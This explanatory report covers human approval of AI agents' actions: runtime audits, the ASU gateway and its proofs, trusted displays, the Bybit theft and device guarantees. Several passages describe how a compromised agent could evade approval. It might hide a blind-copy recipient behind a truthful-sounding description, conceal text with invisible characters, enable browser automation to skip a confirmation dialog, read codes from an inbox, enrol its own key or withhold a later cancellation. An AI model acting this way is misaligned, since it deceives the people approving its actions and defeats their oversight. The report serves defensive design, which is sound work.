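Many agents already pause and ask for approval before they act. The pause usually comes from a runtime, the software library that runs the agent and its tools. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues reported an audit of ten runtimes, including OpenAI's Agents SDK, Google's ADK and LangGraph. They ran test programs against nine of them, with a dummy in place of the language model, and reviewed the code of the tenth.

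To test binding, the researchers checked whether anything could change the action after the person had approved it. A runtime passed if neither software that resumed the paused run through the official interface nor software that could write to the runtime's stored data could change the action. It got a partial mark if it stopped only the first. The results have twelve rows because two runtimes had two approval mechanisms each. Of the eight rows where the researchers could measure binding, three passed, one was partial and four failed.

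The three that passed used different methods. OpenAI's kit ties each approval to one canonical version of the action and rejects a resumed run if its details differ. AutoGen's approval step runs exactly the code the person approved. The kit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, keeps the action's details on the server that carries it out. The four that failed could run an action based on data that had changed since the approval.

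In five rows, an approval could also be reused. It worked only once in normal operation, but it worked again if someone restored the run to an earlier state, because the approval had no nonce or expiry time of its own.

The tests covered the default behaviour of particular runtime versions and did not include closed products such as Claude Code or Cursor. Developers can close several of the gaps themselves. Even a runtime that passes gives a bank little to rely on, because the pause happens on the agent's side and the runtime stores the person's approval as an unsigned note.

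### What the tests and proofs of ASU establish

Kodathala and colleagues also ran 27,108 scripted trials with a fully compromised agent and simulated approvers. When an approval covered a whole session instead of one action, attacks that changed the action after approval or reused the approval succeeded every time. Changing the action also succeeded every time when the approval was a one-time code that wasn't linked to the action. None of these attacks worked against ASU. The researchers say they expected this, since binding an approval to one action removes the opportunity for them. The gateway also verified approvals quickly, taking about 3.4 milliseconds for a passkey approval on a laptop.

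Trials only cover attacks that somebody thought of, so the researchers also modelled ASU in Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for every possible attack. In the model, the agent chooses every action, sees every signature and can send any message to the gateway, over any number of sessions. The researchers wrote 53 statements about ASU and some weaker designs, and Tamarin proved or refuted each one as they had predicted.

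The main result is that if ASU executes an action under an approval, the person approved exactly that action beforehand. It depends on three assumptions:

- **The person decides from the trusted part of the screen.** If they go by the agent's own explanation instead, the agent can describe a small payment to a friend while the order sends a large one to a thief.
- **Only the holder of the device can register the person's first passkey.** Otherwise the agent can register one and approve its own actions. ASU requires a one-time token that reaches the person by a route outside the agent's control.
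- **The page that asks for the signature is honest.** It has to show the order that matches the challenge it sends to the authenticator.

When any one of these three assumptions was removed, Tamarin found the corresponding attack. Some weaker results need fewer assumptions. Proving that an approval works at most once requires none of the three, and proving that the person's authenticator signed the executed action requires only the second.

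The proof assumes a perfect hash function and covers only the model, not the roughly 5,600 lines of code in the gateway. The model omits nonces and expiry times because a fresh identifier for each request already prevents reuse in the model.

The assumption that the page is honest is the hardest for a relying party to prove to anyone else. A dishonest or hacked page could show 480 euros and send the authenticator a challenge for 4,800. The bank would store an order for 4,800 with a valid signature over its hash, and every check in the procedure would succeed. In the leaflet example, the bank serves the page, so a customer who disputes the payment would have to trust the bank's account of what the page displayed.

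## How can anyone know what the person saw before approving?

A bank can hold a customer's valid signature for a payment of 4,800 euros when the customer's screen showed 480. Security engineers call the property that rules this out "what you see is what you sign". Cryptography alone can't provide it, because a signature covers data, while the person reads what software displays on a screen. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the property fails whenever the party that controls the display benefits from a mismatch. The classical remedy is a trusted path from trusted software to the person, ending in a trusted display, which is a screen whose contents the agent cannot alter or imitate.

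The party that supplies the words on a prompt isn't always the one that draws the screen, and the agent may control either:

| Prompt | Who supplies the words | Who draws the screen | What an attacker has to control to mislead the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the agent's chat | The agent | The agent's software | The agent |
| Phone prompt with the agent's text | The agent | An app or page on the phone | The agent |
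| Prompt drawn from the request | Independent code | A page from the relying party or a gateway | The page or the phone |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | The shop, and the bank checks them afterwards | The browser | The browser |
| Android Protected Confirmation | An app, and the bank checks them afterwards | A protected part of the phone | The protected part |
| Hardware wallet | The wallet, from the transaction | The wallet | The wallet, or a person who doesn't read its screen |

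### Prompts the agent writes

The simplest way for an agent to get approval is to ask in the chat, for example "Reply yes to pay the invoice". The agent writes the question and anyone who can write in the chat can answer it, so a bank learns very little from a yes. Kodathala and colleagues cite a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which researchers attacked working agents. One agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both times the answer came from the person who had requested the reset, not from the agent's owner.

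Sending the approval request to the customer's phone can stop the agent from approving it, but the agent may still choose the wording. In an example from the same researchers, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent adds a blind copy to an address of its own, then describes the action as sending the report to the boss with the right subject line. The description is true but omits the blind copy. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the email based on this description, and one explained that "The action matches the user's request exactly". All fifteen refused when the prompt listed both recipients.

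An agent or a malicious tool can also hide information in the text that a prompt displays. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's server send the user a question through a form. Kodathala and colleagues found that the protocol's Python software kit passed on the server's message unchanged, including 400 blank characters and a control character that reverses the order of text. In another test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to a different account produced identical questions, and both payments went through after the user's side accepted. Under the protocol's specification, developers should use a separate web page for sensitive requests, so these findings apply to developers who use the form for them anyway.

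### Drawing the prompt from the request

A relying party can generate the approval prompt from the order it will execute instead of relying on the agent's description. The ASU gateway generates the prompt from the same canonical form of the order that it hashes into the passkey challenge. If the order contains a second recipient, the prompt shows that recipient regardless of what the agent wrote.

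Even honest drawing code can mislead people, because the agent chooses many of the values in the order. ASU therefore has rules for displaying them:

- The title lists every recipient, account and web address, so that none of them can hide in a minor field.
- Invisible characters appear as a visible marker with a count. In one test the agent put a shell command after 3,000 blank characters, which would have pushed it off the screen.
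- Field names that the agent chose appear in a separate section with a fixed prefix. Otherwise an agent could name a field "Verified by client" and make it look like part of the prompt.
- Each value appears in quotation marks with its type, so that two different orders never produce the same prompt.
- The agent's own explanation, if there is one, is in a closed box labelled as untrusted.

Of the runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues audited, only OpenClaw came with an approval prompt that exposes invisible characters and limits length. The others that pass structured details to the prompt leave the application's developer to decide how to display them. Careful designs, such as Google's Agent Payments Protocol, can also have gaps. The customer's signature covers the merchant's identifier, but the protocol's sample prompt shows a name that the merchant chose, so two merchants can look the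 same.

A dispute would also be easier to settle if neither the bank nor the customer ran the code that drew the screen.

### A dialog drawn by the browser

The first version of WebAuthn, in 2019, defined two optional extensions for recording what the person was shown, txAuthSimple for text and txAuthGeneric for images. The bank could send a prompt such as "Pay 480 euros to the printing firm?", and the authenticator would display it before checking the user, then include the text, or a hash of the image, in the data it signed. This required authenticators with screens and browsers that passed the prompt along. The major browsers did not adopt the extensions, and Level 2 of the standard dropped both in 2021.

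Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC) brings the idea back for payments only, and the browser rather than the authenticator draws the prompt. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft from July, gives three reasons not to put payment details in an ordinary passkey challenge. This would misuse a field meant to stop replays, each bank would have to invent its own format, and a plain passkey check does not give regulators the evidence they may want that the customer saw the details. In *Secure Payment Confirmation*, a talk at a Swiss security firm's conference, Verbücheln (2025) adds that someone could pass off a payment approval as a login, or the reverse.

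Suppose the customer pays the printing firm by card on the firm's website, and the bank that issued the card wants an approval:

1. The bank gives the firm a random challenge and a list of the customer's passkeys.
2. The firm's page passes these to the browser, together with the payment details.
3. The browser shows the details in its own dialog, which the page cannot alter or skip.
4. If the customer agrees, the browser adds the details to the client data and starts a passkey check with user verification.
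5. The firm sends the signed result to the bank, which compares each field with what the customer should have seen.

The dialog shows the payee's name, web address or both, the amount and currency, and the card's name and picture. It may also show an extra line about the card and the logos of companies involved in the payment. The signature covers all of these, along with the bank's domain and the address of the page the customer was visiting. The type field reads "payment.get" instead of "webauthn.get", so a bank that checks it won't mistake a payment for a login.

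W3C designed the signed fields to record what the browser displayed, not just what the shop requested. The browser may leave out some logos, but it must also omit them from the signed data. If the card's picture fails to load, the payment normally stops. A shop can choose to let it continue, and then the signed field for the picture is empty.

For the leaflet invoice, SPC would let a customer who reads the dialog catch an agent that enters 4,800 euros. It would be less useful against a forged invoice, because the payee fields hold a name and a web address but not a bank account number. SPC also has no equivalent for the confirmation email.

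The guarantee depends on the browser. According to W3C, neither a malicious website nor malicious code on an honest one can bypass the dialog. But an agent may control the whole browser. W3C defines an automatic mode for testing websites, in which the browser skips the dialog and acts as if the customer had read and accepted it. The browser should first check that a program is controlling it for automation, but many browser agents control the browser in this way. In principle, an agent could turn this mode on and have the customer pass a passkey check without seeing the amount. None of the signed fields records whether the dialog appeared.

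SPC can also add a second signature from a browser-bound key, which the browser creates for one device and never exports. W3C added it because some regulators may not accept a synchronised passkey as proof that the customer has a particular device. If the bank has seen the key before, it has evidence that the same browser on the same device handled the payment. This helps against an attacker on another computer, but not against an agent in the customer's own browser.

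W3C has described SPC as a "user consent layer" on top of WebAuthn. Chrome has implemented SPC, but W3C requires two independent implementations before the draft can advance. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* lists SPC support among the new features of its security keys, under a heading that includes approval of agents' actions. The July draft still directs browsers to use authenticators built into the phone or laptop, so owners of these keys may have to wait for browsers to support them for SPC.

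### Android's protected screen

A browser is a large program on an operating system that may itself be compromised. Android Protected Confirmation avoids relying on either one on supported phones with Android 9 or later. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* describes a small program that displays the prompt and reads the person's answer. It runs in the phone's trusted execution environment, which the hardware isolates from Android. The design aims to remain secure even if an attacker controls Android's kernel, the core of the operating system.

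The bank's app first creates a signing key that works only after such a confirmation. The phone supplies an attestation that flags this restriction, and the bank checks it before accepting the key. For each payment, the bank sends a nonce, and the app asks the protected program to display a prompt such as "Pay 480 euros to the printing firm?". If the customer approves, the program returns the exact text it displayed together with the nonce, and the key signs both.

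The app can attach other data to the request, including the whole payment order, but the customer never sees that data. Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation* warns relying parties never to assume that the attached data matches the prompt. A compromised app could display 480 euros and attach an order for 4,800. The bank must therefore take the details from the signed text. Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt* recommends that the bank generate the sentence with the same code as the app and check that its version is identical to the app's.

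This comes closer to "what you see is what you sign" than SPC does, because the signature covers the words on the screen and the software that drew them is small and isolated. According to the documentation, the signature indicates with very high confidence that the user saw the statement and agreed to it. That claim is a little too strong, because the protected program can establish that the words were on the screen and someone accepted them, but not that the person read them. The prompt may also be unavailable when accessibility services are running, which could exclude customers who use a screen reader.

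Android Open Source Project's *Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation*, a note on a source code change, says the feature was retired because it was expensive for phone makers and few app developers used it. Each maker had to write and maintain a substantial amount of display code for its own devices, and makers could not share one version. Developers could instead use ordinary keys that require a fingerprint or PIN, which the note calls less secure but more widespread. Those keys give evidence of who approved but don't come with a trusted display.

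It is unclear whether Android has formally retired the feature. Bires's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* undid a set of the deprecation changes in order to "fix inadvertent partial deprecation". Google's developer reference, updated in February 2026, still describes the feature without marking it as deprecated. Either way, a bank can't count on its customers having phones that support it.

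### Hardware wallets and the Bybit theft

People who hold large amounts of cryptocurrency often keep their keys in a hardware wallet, a small device with its own screen and buttons. The owner's computer prepares a transaction, the wallet displays it, and the owner presses a button to sign. Because the computer cannot draw on the wallet's screen, the wallet can serve as a trusted display.

This only helps if the screen shows something the owner can understand. A wallet may show a simple transfer as an amount and a recipient, but a complicated transaction only as a hash or a long string of data. Approving a transaction without seeing its details in readable form is called blind signing.

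In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by getting its authorised signers to approve the wrong transaction. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Bybit was making a routine transfer out of offline storage, which several people had to approve. According to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, the signers used a web interface from another company, Safe, which showed them a legitimate transaction while their hardware wallets received a different one.

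Bybit (2025) reported that two outside firms, Sygnia and Verichains, had found no sign that Bybit's own infrastructure had been compromised. Bybit had an obvious interest in that finding, but the account from its supplier, Safe, agrees with it. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports Sygnia's interim conclusion that the attack came from Safe's infrastructure, and Safe's confirmation that attackers had used one of its machines to propose a disguised transaction.

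The theft shows that approvals can be valid even when the signers didn't consent to what happened. The right people signed with the right keys, and the signatures matched the transaction that took place. Requiring several signers didn't help, because they all relied on the same false display. A second approver adds much less evidence of what people saw if both approvers get their information from the same source.

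The signers' hardware wallets should have been the safeguard. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Bybit's chief executive, one of the signers, said he had not checked the transaction on his wallet's screen before signing. An investigator at Chainalysis, which helped trace the money, told *Communications of the ACM* that the signers had approved without verifying the full details on the device. Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the exchange Binance, asked publicly whether the cause was blind signing or signers who hadn't checked properly. If the wallets displayed readable details, reading them would have been enough to stop the theft, but if they showed only a hash, the signers would have needed a reliable value to compare it with.

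Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends a method that works in either case. The signers compute the transaction's hash on a separate, secure computer and compare it byte by byte with the hash shown on the wallet. This is sensible when $1.5 billion is at stake, but hardly anyone would do it for a 480-euro invoice, so everyday approvals need a display that people can simply read.

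### Comparing agent-written and independent prompts

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues measured how much the source of the prompt matters, using simulated approvers and language models in place of people.

The first experiment replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack from AgentDojo, a collection of prompt-injection tests. Each time, the agent requested the attacker's action but described it as the user's. The approver was a program that compared the approval prompt with the user's task. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the approval prompt and 3% of the time when the gateway generated it from the request. All the attacks in that 3% used actions that the gateway allowed without asking for approval, such as fetching a web page.

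The program never skips a line, and the researchers treat it as better than any person. The experiment therefore mostly measures whether the prompt contained the information needed to refuse. Another simulated approver believed the agent's text whenever it was visible. Attacks on this approver succeeded at a rate of 0.54 with both prompts, because the gateway's version still included the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation reduced the rate to 0.05.

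The researchers also tried a prompt that showed only the payee and the amount, as in traditional payment approvals. This time the agent described its actions honestly, and the simulated approver missed differences at rates the researchers had assumed. With the short prompt, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% with the full one. The short prompt left out details such as an email's subject, text and extra recipients.

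A separate device added nothing measurable in these experiments. When the gateway's code drew the same prompt on the agent's own computer, the results matched those for the phone in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and approver. The other three differed because only the phone version offered to allow similar actions in future. However, the experiments never let the attacker take over the computer's display, which is the main threat a phone would protect against.

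In the second experiment, fifteen language models from nine companies judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. These results apply directly to agent systems that already use a model as the approver.

| | Agent-written prompt | Prompt drawn from the request |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused, all models | 30% | 98% |
| Range between models | 13% to 52% | 90% to 100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

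Every model did better with the independent prompt. The biggest improvements were for attacks that the agent's description left out, such as hidden recipients, which the models never caught from the description and always caught from the full prompt. The source of the prompt mattered much less for lookalike web addresses. The models caught 96% of these even from the agent's text, because the agent repeated the suspicious address. The full prompt was least effective when the agent had substituted a plausible value in plain view. The models caught 88% of those attacks. Removing the agent's explanation barely affected their decisions, so they seem to have read the trusted fields when they had them.

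The models refused 16% of harmless requests, which would make an approval system very annoying, but most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test material. The researchers had used dummy text, such as "report placeholder", where a real email would have a message or an attached report. The agent's description didn't mention the dummy text, but the full prompt displayed it, and the models reasonably objected to sending a placeholder instead of a report. They gave this reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%.

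The same flaw could have made the models look better at catching attacks than they were, but only 81 of the 1,348 refused attacks mentioned the placeholder. Even if all 81 counted as missed, the models would have caught 92%. A real system could still have a milder version of the problem, since a prompt that shows more details gives the approver more to object to.

No people took part in either experiment, so the results don't show how many customers would notice that the amount was 4,800 euros instead of 480. They are still a good reason to build prompts from the request, because nobody can object to a blind copy that isn't on the screen.

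## Can a service tell the person's approval from the agent's?

A bank that shows its own approval prompt still has to work out whether the person or the agent answered it. The agent may be able to press the button or read the inbox that receives the confirmation code. According to Breckenridge and colleagues, banks that cannot tell authorised agents from rogue ones have begun to block agents or limit them to reading account information.

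The same researchers asked what an approval procedure needs so that a service can tell a person's approval from an agent's. They call a procedure that allows this "inalienable" because the agent cannot remove the human from it. They proved their results for all possible procedures, so one can rule out whole groups of products without testing each one.

### Two requirements for an approval procedure

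In the leaflet example, the parties are the customer, the bank and the customer's computer. The agent fully controls the computer, so it can read whatever the customer types, decide what appears on the screen and send the bank any message.

An approval procedure starts with enrolment, which gives the bank a verification key *vk*. When the customer later approves an order *m*, the bank receives a proof π and runs Verify(*vk*, *m*, π), which returns 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't.

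Breckenridge and colleagues require such a procedure to have two properties. Completeness means that if everyone follows the procedure and the customer approves *m*, the bank ends up with a proof that passes. Approval-binding means that the agent can never produce a valid proof for an order the customer didn't approve:

Verify(*vk*, *m*, π) = 1 ⇒ the customer received a request for *m* and approved it

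Either property is easy to achieve alone. A bank that rejects every order has approval-binding, and a bank that accepts every order has completeness.

Approval-binding has to hold even if the agent interferes from the start, so a procedure fails if the agent can enrol a key of its own. The agent may also open any number of requests at once. The definition doesn't cover replay, so the bank still has to put a nonce in each order.

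### Why the agent's own computer is not enough

Suppose every message between the customer and the bank passes through the computer that the agent controls. No procedure can then be both complete and approval-binding. The reasoning is short:

1. The customer starts without any secret that the agent lacks. Everything the customer learns afterwards arrives through the computer, where the agent can read it.
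2. The agent therefore knows everything relevant that the customer knows, and it also knows the procedure.
3. The bank asks about a payment of 4,800 euros, and the customer refuses. The agent works out what the customer would have sent after agreeing, and sends that instead.
4. The bank receives exactly the messages it would get from a customer who had agreed. Completeness obliges it to accept those messages, so it accepts the payment.

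Even a customer who could do cryptography in their head would have no advantage over the agent, which could do the same calculation with the same information. A puzzle that only humans could solve would distinguish the person from the agent, but Breckenridge and colleagues note that the traditional methods for detecting bots are increasingly ineffective against agents.

A secret such as a password or a PIN helps a service tell the customer from the agent only until the customer first types it into the computer. After that, the agent has it too.

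*A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) had already used this kind of argument for people with compromised computers. It found that they generally need a trusted device, but that a printed sheet can be enough. In one example, an election authority gives each voter a sheet with a secret code for every candidate. The voter types in the code for their choice, and the computer passes it to the authority, which looks it up. The computer can't tell which candidate the code stands for or find the code for a different one.

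The sheet works because an election has a fixed list of candidates. A payment can have any amount and any payee, so nobody could print a code for each possible order. A sheet of general-purpose codes would not help either, because the agent could attach the code the customer typed for the 480-euro payment to one for 4,800 euros.

Many existing approval steps rely on things the agent can reach through the computer, such as pauses built into agent software and codes sent to an inbox the agent can read. In experiments by Breckenridge and colleagues, AI agents got past such steps.

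Some of these steps are still useful. The impossibility result assumes that the agent has taken over the computer, and restricted permissions or screening for prompt injection may prevent that. Breckenridge and colleagues accept that these defences work in many cases, but a bank cannot see from the outside whether they did. Circle, which offers cryptocurrency wallets for agents, now warns its customers never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email account, because Circle sends its codes there. The advice is sensible, but it leaves the customer responsible for keeping the agent away from the codes.

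### What a separate device has to provide

The way out is to add something that the agent doesn't control, usually a separate device. It is not enough for the device to be honest. The main theorem in Breckenridge and colleagues gives the exact conditions on its connections to the customer and the bank. In this theorem, a confidential connection is one that the agent cannot read, and an authentic connection is one on which it cannot alter or insert messages. A working procedure exists if and only if:

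(device → customer is confidential, or customer → device is authentic)

and

(bank → device is confidential, or device → bank is authentic)

The device must either show the customer something the agent cannot read or receive something from the customer that the agent cannot forge. It must also either receive a secret from the bank or send the bank a message the agent cannot forge.

If the device has no suitable connection to the customer, the agent can imitate the customer to the device. If the device has no suitable connection to the bank, the agent can imitate the device in software, and the bank will enrol the imitation's key. The earlier impossibility argument applies in both cases.

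To prove that the conditions are also sufficient, the researchers constructed a procedure for every combination. For enrolment, a device that can send the bank an authentic message creates a key pair and sends the public key. If the device can only receive secrets, the bank sends it a temporary key, which the device uses to sign its new public key. The ASU gateway's one-time token for registering a first passkey serves a similar purpose.

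For approval, a device with an unforgeable input signs the order once the customer has entered or confirmed it there. A device that has only a private screen can still be used, but the procedure is more roundabout:

1. The bank sends the order *m* to the device through the agent's computer.
2. The device picks a random code *c* and shows the customer both *m* and *c*.
3. If the customer agrees, they type *m* and *c* into the agent's computer, which passes them to the device.
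4. The device compares them with what it displayed and signs *m* if they match.

The agent gets *c* when the customer types it, but by then the customer has approved the order, and the code works only for that order. Even if the agent can put a false order on the device's screen, it has no code that the device would accept. The proof assumes that nobody can guess the code. With a real six-digit code, each guess would have a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so the device would need to limit the number of attempts.

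Basin and colleagues allow the device and the server to share keys beforehand. Breckenridge and colleagues start without shared keys, so the central question becomes how the bank first learns the device's key. Some otherwise good products fail at this step.

The theorem gives a reason to use a second device, though adding one made no measurable difference in the experiments by Kodathala and colleagues. Their own argument for the phone is that malicious code on the computer could reach both the confirmation and the decision. They haven't tested whether people also read more carefully on a separate device.

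### Customers who want the agent to approve

Some customers may want the agent to approve actions for them, so Breckenridge and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. The weak guarantee assumes that the customer doesn't help the agent bypass the procedure. The strong one holds even if the customer tries to hand approval over to the agent.

The strong guarantee is meant to stop customers from arranging things so that nobody has to press the button, for example by copying the signing key into software that the agent controls, registering a second authenticator for the agent, or switching off the fingerprint check. It doesn't stop them from pressing the button for everything the agent proposes. That counts as approval in the model, because pressing the button is a physical act by a person.

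Whether the bank can tell the customer's approval from the agent's depends mostly on the key. The bank needs attestation to know that the key is in the device. That is enough if the customer is honest, because they won't share the key even if they have a copy. If the customer wants to delegate approval to the agent, the attestation must also show that the customer cannot let the agent stand in for the device. Researchers call such a key "encumbered".

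| The device's key | Enough if the customer is honest? | Enough if the customer wants to delegate? |
|---|---|---|
| Not attested | No | No |
| Attested, but the customer can share it | Yes | No |
| Attested and encumbered | Yes | Yes |

Even a good key is useless if the agent can control what the customer agrees to. A button press gives the device a single bit, which shows that the customer agreed but not what they agreed to. If the device has a trusted display, the press means the customer agreed to the order shown there. A keypad also solves the problem, because the customer can type the amount and account number directly into the device.

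The agent must also be unable to produce the input itself. Many agents operate apps through accessibility tools, which can read the screen, tap buttons and type text, so an ordinary tap on a phone's touchscreen is weak evidence that a human approved the action. A fingerprint is stronger evidence, because the sensor passes its reading to secure hardware instead of to the operating system.

Breckenridge and colleagues give a device credit only for properties that someone checking the proof can confirm. If a phone can't produce evidence that its screen is secure, they treat the screen as insecure, however good it is. This is harsh on some products that probably work well, but a bank relying on the proof can't inspect the customer's screen itself.

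### Which devices qualify

Applying these tests to ten kinds of device and app, the researchers found that most familiar ones gave neither guarantee. The table covers the main cases:

| Device or method | What it lacks | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message or email | A private channel, and a key | Neither |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | A secret that the agent never sees | Neither |
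| Push-approval app | Evidence of where the key came from | Neither |
| FIDO2 security key | A screen | Neither |
| Bank card and reader | A key that the customer cannot share | Weak |
| Wultra Talisman | – | Strong |
| Ledger wallet with a purpose-built app | – | Strong |
| Phone with the Countersign app | – | Strong |

**One-time codes** fail in almost every way. An agent with access to the customer's inbox or messages can read the code. Senders are also easy to fake, so the customer can't be sure a message is from the bank. Authenticator apps such as Google Authenticator avoid sending codes by calculating them on the phone from a secret shared with the service. But the customer usually gets that secret by scanning a QR code on the computer's screen, where the agent can copy it and generate codes without the phone. The app also doesn't show the order being approved, and its code works for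 any action until it expires.

**Push-approval apps** come much closer. Breckenridge and colleagues examined Duo Mobile, which lets any service send a request to a customer's phone, in the most secure configuration they could find. It required a biometric check for each approval, and weaker alternatives, such as text messages, were switched off. The app shows the action, the agent can't fake the fingerprint, and the private key stays on the phone. But the service receives the public key through the agent's computer, with no evidence of where the key was created, so it can't distinguish the genuine app's key from one that the agent made and enrolled.

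Duo checks the phone and the app for tampering, but this check doesn't cover the enrolled key. The app also signs an identifier that Duo chose, not the order itself, so an outsider can't use the signature to prove what the customer approved. Both problems look fixable, and the researchers urge makers of such apps to add a mode that fixes them.

**FIDO2 security keys**, such as YubiKeys, have the opposite weakness. Their signing keys are attested and can't leave the device, so the bank can be confident that a signature came from a security key. But the device has no screen, so the customer has to rely on the agent's computer to find out what a touch will approve. The World app, an identity app, also fails, because the platform requesting approval can supply the description the user sees.

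**Bank card readers** give the weak guarantee. In the mode meant for payments, the customer puts their card into a small offline reader, then enters the PIN and details such as the amount and account number. The card's chip calculates a code from these details, and the customer types it into the bank's website. The agent can't change the amount without making the code wrong. But the secret is in the card, which also works in other readers, so a customer who wanted the agent to approve payments could leave the card in a reader connected to the computer and tell the agent the PIN.

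The Wultra Talisman, which banks and other organisations issue to their customers, gives the strong guarantee. It has its own screen and buttons, and an attested key that stays in a secure chip.

Ledger's hardware wallets also have the right hardware. Each wallet can create an endorsement key, which never leaves its secure chip and produces signatures that identify the app requesting them. But Breckenridge and colleagues found that no app Ledger ships offers such a key for approvals. Most Ledger apps sign with keys derived from a recovery phrase, which the owner keeps in case the wallet breaks. The owner could enter that phrase into software the agent controls, so even an attested key derived from it would give only the weak guarantee.

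This affects how much an outside service can rely on Ledger's own product for agents. According to SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026), the company released a toolkit in July that lets agents read balances and draft cryptocurrency transactions but not move funds without approval on the hardware. The toolkit is a good way for owners to keep an agent from spending their money, provided they read the screen and don't give away the recovery phrase. But an outside service that sees the signature has to trust that the owner kept the phrase from the agent.

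### The Countersign prototype

Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype called Countersign to show that ordinary phones can give the strong guarantee. Kumaresan's *counter-sign* (2026) proposes a separate, similarly named protocol for authorising agents' actions.

At enrolment, Countersign creates a signing key in the device's secure hardware. It sends the bank the public key, along with attestation evidence tied to a new challenge from the bank. To approve a payment on a phone, the customer reads the order in the app and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. The key then signs the exact text the app displayed.

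**On Android**, the bank receives two kinds of evidence. A certificate from the phone's hardware, traceable to Google, shows which app created the key, that the key can't leave the phone, and that every use of it requires a biometric check. A Google service called Play Integrity reports whether the phone runs an unmodified, certified version of Android with recent security updates, and whether the app matches the one on Google Play. Countersign requests a new report for every approval.

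The bank needs the report because the secure hardware can verify only that the fingerprint matched, not what was on the screen. It depends on the app to display the order it will sign, and on Android to stop other software from interfering. Countersign prevents other apps from drawing over the approval screen and checks that nothing is covering it. An accessibility tool could still read the screen, but that wouldn't help the agent supply a fingerprint.

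This leaves a gap if an attacker takes over the core of Android while the phone is running. The phone checks its system software when it starts, so Play Integrity may keep reporting no problem until the next restart. A protected screen like the one in Android Protected Confirmation would remove the need to trust Android for this, and the researchers ask phone makers to provide one.

**On an iPhone**, the bank has to trust more. Apple's attestation gives limited evidence of whether someone has jailbroken the phone (removed Apple's restrictions on its software). The bank also relies on the app to report that a face or fingerprint scan is required, whereas on Android the hardware certifies this. Countersign gives the strong guarantee on an iPhone only if nobody has jailbroken it. That assumption is awkward because the guarantee is supposed to cover customers who want to get round the procedure,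 and they can jailbreak their own phones.

A **Ledger wallet** shows the order on a separate device where the agent can't run code, so the bank doesn't have to trust a phone's operating system. The customer approves the order by pressing both buttons on a Nano X or holding a finger on the touchscreen of a Flex or Stax, and the wallet signs with its endorsement key. The bank still has to trust Ledger's hardware, its system software and the root key behind its certificates, but the wallet contains much less software than a phone. The customer also has to own a Ledger wallet, and few people would buy one to pay for leaflets.

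The researchers tested all three versions on a Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex. The phone version seems to suit most banks better because customers already have phones, although each bank would have to change its systems to accept the proofs.

Countersign also has no way to recover a lost key, so a customer who loses their phone would have to enrol again. Many authenticator apps make recovery easier with backups or codes by text message, but a customer could use those to set the agent up as a second approver, which would undermine the strong guarantee. Banks would therefore need a recovery process as strict as the original enrolment. They would also depend on Apple and Google, whose servers must be working for a customer to enrol a phone. On Android, an outage could presumably stop approvals too, since each one needs a new integrity report.

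### Borrowed devices, robots and careless approval

The guarantees establish that a human approved the order on an enrolled device, but not which human. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the bank has already connected the device to the right customer, for example by enrolling it in a session that began before the agent took control of the computer. If a thief enrols their own phone on the customer's account, the bank will receive valid proofs that a human approved each payment.

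A customer could also lend an enrolled device to someone else. The researchers say that only biometric authentication on every approval would prevent this, and they leave the problem outside their model. Countersign asks for a biometric check each time, but a colleague's fingerprint may also be enrolled on the phone.

The researchers also assume in their model that agents can't physically touch devices. A determined customer could build a machine to press the button, but the researchers consider the need to build one a significant barrier and add that such a customer would find it hard to deny responsibility. An agent could plausibly exploit a software flaw without its owner's knowledge, but it is much less plausible that it secretly pressed a button on their desk. The assumption probably matters more for a hardware wallet than for a phone, since a motor that presses two buttons is easier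 to build than a convincing fake fingerprint.

An agent that can't forge approvals can still choose which ones to deliver. Suppose the customer approves a payment, notices a mistake, and approves a cancellation. The agent could deliver the first approval and withhold the second, and the bank would still have valid proof that the customer approved the payment. The researchers leave it to each service to handle such cases and to decide which actions need approval.

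They also leave out whether the customer reads the order. A customer who confirms fifty payments without looking at the screen gives the bank fifty valid proofs, even if one payment is for 4,800 euros instead of the intended 480.

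## What does a signed approval record contain, and who can check it?

An approval record is a signed statement, kept after the event, that a given key approved a given action. A bank checks a customer's approval just before it pays, but if the customer later denies approving the 480-euro payment, an auditor, a court or the printing firm may need to check it again, perhaps years afterwards and without access to the bank's systems. The record is useful to them only to the extent that they can check it without relying on the bank.

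### Why a company's own log is weak evidence

Most approvals today leave only a log entry. Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, describes the typical approval as a click in a workflow tool, which the tool's operator stores in a database it can edit. In a dispute over the leaflets, the operator may be the bank, so the bank would have written the evidence about its own conduct. The log may be accurate, but an outsider can't tell whether someone has edited it.

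A company can make edits to its log easier to detect by including in each entry a hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry then breaks the chain from that point on. This exposes an intruder's change to a single line, but the company can recalculate every later hash, so outsiders also need a copy of at least one hash, kept where the company can't change it. Sealing the entries with a shared secret doesn't help outsiders either, and Schrock bars shared secrets from everything that an outsider has to verify.

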